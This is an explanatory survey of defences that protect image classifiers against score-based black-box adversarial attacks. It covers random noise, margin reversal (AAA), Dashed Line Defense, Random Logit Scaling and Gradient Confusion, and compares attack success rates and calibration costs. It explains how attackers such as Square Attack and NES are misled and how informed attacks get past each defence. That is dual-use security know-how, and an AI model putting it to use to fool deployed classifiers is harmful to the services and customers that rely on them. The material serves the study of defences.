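The signal in a finite difference is very small, so noise can easily exceed it. The two values in an antithetic pair with probe size h typically differ by 2h‖g‖, while the noise in that difference is about √2·ν‖g‖. With h = 0.001 and ν = 0.01, the noise is about seven times as large as the signal. The noise averages out because it doesn't favour any direction, but at these values an NES attacker would need about 51 times as many pairs to match the accuracy of a noise-free estimate.

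In an accept-or-reject test, the noise affects both the new margin and the recorded best. The attacker keeps the lowest margin she has seen, which tends to be one that the noise lowered. Later proposals have to beat this artificially low value, so she rejects some real improvements. A full-size change to a large square is still more likely than a small probe to have an effect larger than the noise.

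Dashtbani and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a limit of 10,000 queries. RND with ν = 0.01 mainly made NES use more queries, raising its average from 1,406 to 2,092 per success while reducing its success rate only from 99.3% to 97.0%. The success rate of Bandits fell much further, from 99.6% to 53.2%, probably in part because Bandits usually probes with smaller changes than NES. The Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 85.9%.

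Doubling the noise reduced the success rate of NES to 83.8% and that of the Square Attack to 75.5%, but Bandits stayed at 53%. On all three CIFAR-10 networks in the same study, Bandits succeeded more often with the stronger noise. The noise can cause misclassifications, so each query gives an attacker another chance. An image that succeeds this way may fool the service only some of the time.

RND also lowered accuracy for honest customers in this test, by 0.9 percentage points at ν = 0.01 and 2.1 points at ν = 0.02. It offers less protection than this test suggests against an attacker who knows about the randomness. Dashtbani and colleagues' most effective attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, a Square Attack designed for randomized models, succeeded on 97.0% of images at ν = 0.01.

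### Reshaping the margin

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a 2022 defence from Sizhe Chen's group, changes the scores after the network has made its prediction. The simpler version divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the order within each one. For a true margin L, the attacker sees

2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L

where ⌊L/τ⌋ is L/τ rounded down. With τ = 6, a true logit margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2.

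A finite difference inside an interval then has the right size but the wrong sign, so an attacker who estimates gradients moves away from success. An attacker who tests each change and accepts or rejects it will reject one that lowers the true margin from 5 to 4, because the displayed margin rises. She may still make progress if a single change is large enough to reach the next interval, where the displayed margin drops sharply.

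An attacker who knows about this version can easily correct for the reversal. The later version, AAA-sine, adds a wave to the margin instead, so the displayed slope is right in some places and wrong in others. On the ImageNet classifier used for RND, Dashtbani and colleagues measured success rates of 57.2% for the Square Attack and 41.0% for SignHunter against AAA-sine. They didn't run NES or Bandits against it, so the Bandits result in the table above is better evidence on gradient estimation.

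AAA does little harm to honest customers and can even make the scores more accurate. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, AAA-sine reduced this error from 0.027 to 0.022, because the method also adjusts the scores for calibration. Its main drawback is the added time, since the published settings run 100 optimisation steps for each output.

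Two groups have since tested AAA-sine against informed attackers, and both found it much weaker. In the test by Dashtbani and colleagues, the Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 classifier rose from 45.8% to 81.4%, although successful attacks took an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115. Fu and colleagues found a similar weakness on three ImageNet classifiers.

### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense (DLD) to avoid the regular pattern in AAA. It also divides margins into intervals of length τ, but then cuts each interval into narrow strips that alternate between two rules. If r is the distance of the true margin above the bottom of its interval, the attacker sees that bottom value plus

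- hτ + (1 − h)r in half of the strips, where a better image gets a lower displayed margin
- hτ − hr in the other half, where a better image gets a higher one

Here h is a setting between 0 and 1, not the probe size. The published tests use τ = 6, h = 0.3 and strips 0.12 wide.

Suppose the true margin is 5.1, which DLD displays as 5.37. The attacker finds an image with a true margin of 5.0, which DLD displays as 0.3, and accepts it. A further improvement to 4.9 appears as 5.23, and one to 4.0 appears as 0.6. Every true margin from 0 up to 5 appears larger than 0.3, so the attacker will reject every later improvement until she happens to find an image that the network misclassifies.

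Within one strip, a finite difference is either 0.7 or −0.3 times the true slope. An NES attacker moves the right way in the first kind of strip, but in the second kind she moves back towards the strip above. With small steps, she could therefore move back and forth at the boundary between them. Fu and colleagues report no results for gradient-estimating attacks, so no measurement confirms this.

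They tested the Square Attack with 2,500 queries per image on 1,000 ImageNet images that each network classified correctly without a defence. The table gives the share still classified correctly under attack. "Lowest" is the lowest share across the ordinary attack and three versions modified for defended services. RND used ν = 0.01.

| Network | Attack | No defence | RND | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
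| WideResNet-50 | Ordinary | 1.6% | 46.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| WideResNet-50 | Lowest | 1.6% | 46.4% | 36.8% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | Ordinary | 3.1% | 49.8% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| RegNet-Y | Lowest | 3.1% | 49.8% | 41.5% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | Ordinary | 15.1% | 71.3% | 70.5% | 91.0% |
| MaxViT-T | Lowest | 15.1% | 71.3% | 56.3% | 81.4% |

DLD had the best result in every row, but the informed tests are less demanding than they look, because the modified attack that did best against DLD is weak in general. On WideResNet-50, it left 58.1% of the images correctly classified with no defence and 60.9% with DLD. On the other two networks, DLD raised accuracy under this attack by only 4.8 and 3.4 points. Fu and colleagues describe their result as an equilibrium between attacker and defender, but that holds only among the few attacks they tried, and a stronger informed attack could change the ranking.

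They also prove a bound for a slightly simplified, random version of DLD. It assumes that the true margin starts at τ or more and that each proposal changes it by less than e. If each displayed margin follows the first rule with probability p, an ordinary attack succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ − e)/e⌋, even with unlimited queries. For τ = 6, e = 0.5 and p = 0.5, the bound is about 0.05%. The ordinary Square Attack still succeeded on 27.7% of images on WideResNet-50, presumably because some images start with a smaller margin and because the attack's starting stripes change the whole image at once.

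DLD needs almost no computation and never changes the label, but it may badly distort the confidence scores that customers use. With two classes, a logit margin of 5 means a probability of 99.3% for the top class. If DLD displays that margin as 0.3, the probability appears to be 57%.

### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the logits by a single random number m, drawn anew for each query. This raises the ratio between any two class probabilities to the power m, so the ranking of the classes never changes. If two classes have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, their margin of 0.40 appears as 0.21 when m = 0.5 and as 0.97 when m = 5.

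The two queries in a finite difference get different factors, so the measured difference can be 0.76 when the true one is 0.001. In an accept-or-reject test, a small factor makes a useless proposal look good. The attacker accepts it and records a margin that later proposals can hardly beat. RND has a similar effect, but with smaller errors.

The results on ImageNet fit this account. With m between 0.5 and 1,000, the Square Attack succeeded on 48.5% of images, averaging 14 queries per success, and Bandits succeeded on 27.5%, averaging 21. Most of these successes must have come almost immediately. No defence that preserves the label can prevent them, because the first few patterns already fool the network. NES still succeeded on 56.9% of images and needed 2,651 queries on average. The random factors don't depend on the probe direction, so their effect on NES's estimates probably averages out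 to some extent.

Accuracy on unattacked images stays the same, but calibration gets worse. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the calibration error rose from 0.027 to 0.040 with factors up to 10, and to 0.045 with factors up to 1,000. The classifier is wrong on 4.5% of test images, so it would also have a calibration error of 0.045 if it reported complete certainty every time. When factors can go up to 1,000, about 99% of them exceed 10, so the defence pushes nearly every top score close to 1 and returns little more than the label.

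Knowledge of the defence helps an attacker considerably. On CIFAR-10, the Square Attack designed for randomized models succeeded on up to 76% of images, compared with about 36% to 40% for the ordinary attack in the same tests. This was still well below the 97.0% it achieved against RND. Dashtbani and colleagues concede that enough repeated observations could remove the effect of the randomness, though this would take many more queries.

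### Gradient confusion

The Gradient Confusion Defense is deterministic. For each query, it computes how the logits change with the input, then searches for altered probabilities whose margin has a gradient pointing away from the true one. It keeps the top class and is meant to change the probabilities by at most 0.5 in total. A finite difference then measures the slope of the altered margin, so more queries give a more accurate estimate of the wrong gradient.

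Javeri and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often an attacker using random search makes the wrong decision. If θ is the angle between the true and displayed gradients, random changes that are small enough lead to a wrong decision with probability at least about θ/180°, so at 90° the attacker does no better than chance.

The angles they measured were smaller than that. Over 100 steps of the Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was mostly between 25 and 28 degrees, which corresponds to a wrong decision about one time in seven. On a linear loss, an attacker who followed a gradient turned by 26 degrees would still make 90% of the possible progress per step. That loss of progress is too small to explain why the Square Attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 30.7%. AAA reduced the success rate to 43.4% with an average angle of only 8 to 10 degrees. Jumps in the displayed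 margin may matter more, because angles describe very small changes and the Square Attack makes large ones.

Gradient confusion was a less dominant defence on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of ImageNet images against gradient confusion and 26.7% against AAA, while SignHunter succeeded on 21.4% and 15.1%, respectively. Bandits did slightly worse against gradient confusion, succeeding on 21.9% of images compared with 22.3% against AAA.

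The method preserves accuracy but distorts the scores more than three other defences. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the total change in the probabilities averaged 0.58, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling, 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for RND. This average exceeds the intended limit of 0.5, perhaps because the method rescales the probabilities after the search. The method also makes each prediction take about 15% longer.

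Javeri and colleagues tested two informed versions of the Square Attack on ViT-B/16. The better one succeeded on 30.1% of images against gradient confusion, 36.2% against Random Logit Scaling and 40.5% against AAA. But neither was designed for gradient confusion. One is meant to cancel randomness, which this defence doesn't have, and the other exploits the wave in AAA. Against gradient confusion, both did worse than the ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.8% of images, so it remains unclear how well the defence would resist an attack designed for it.
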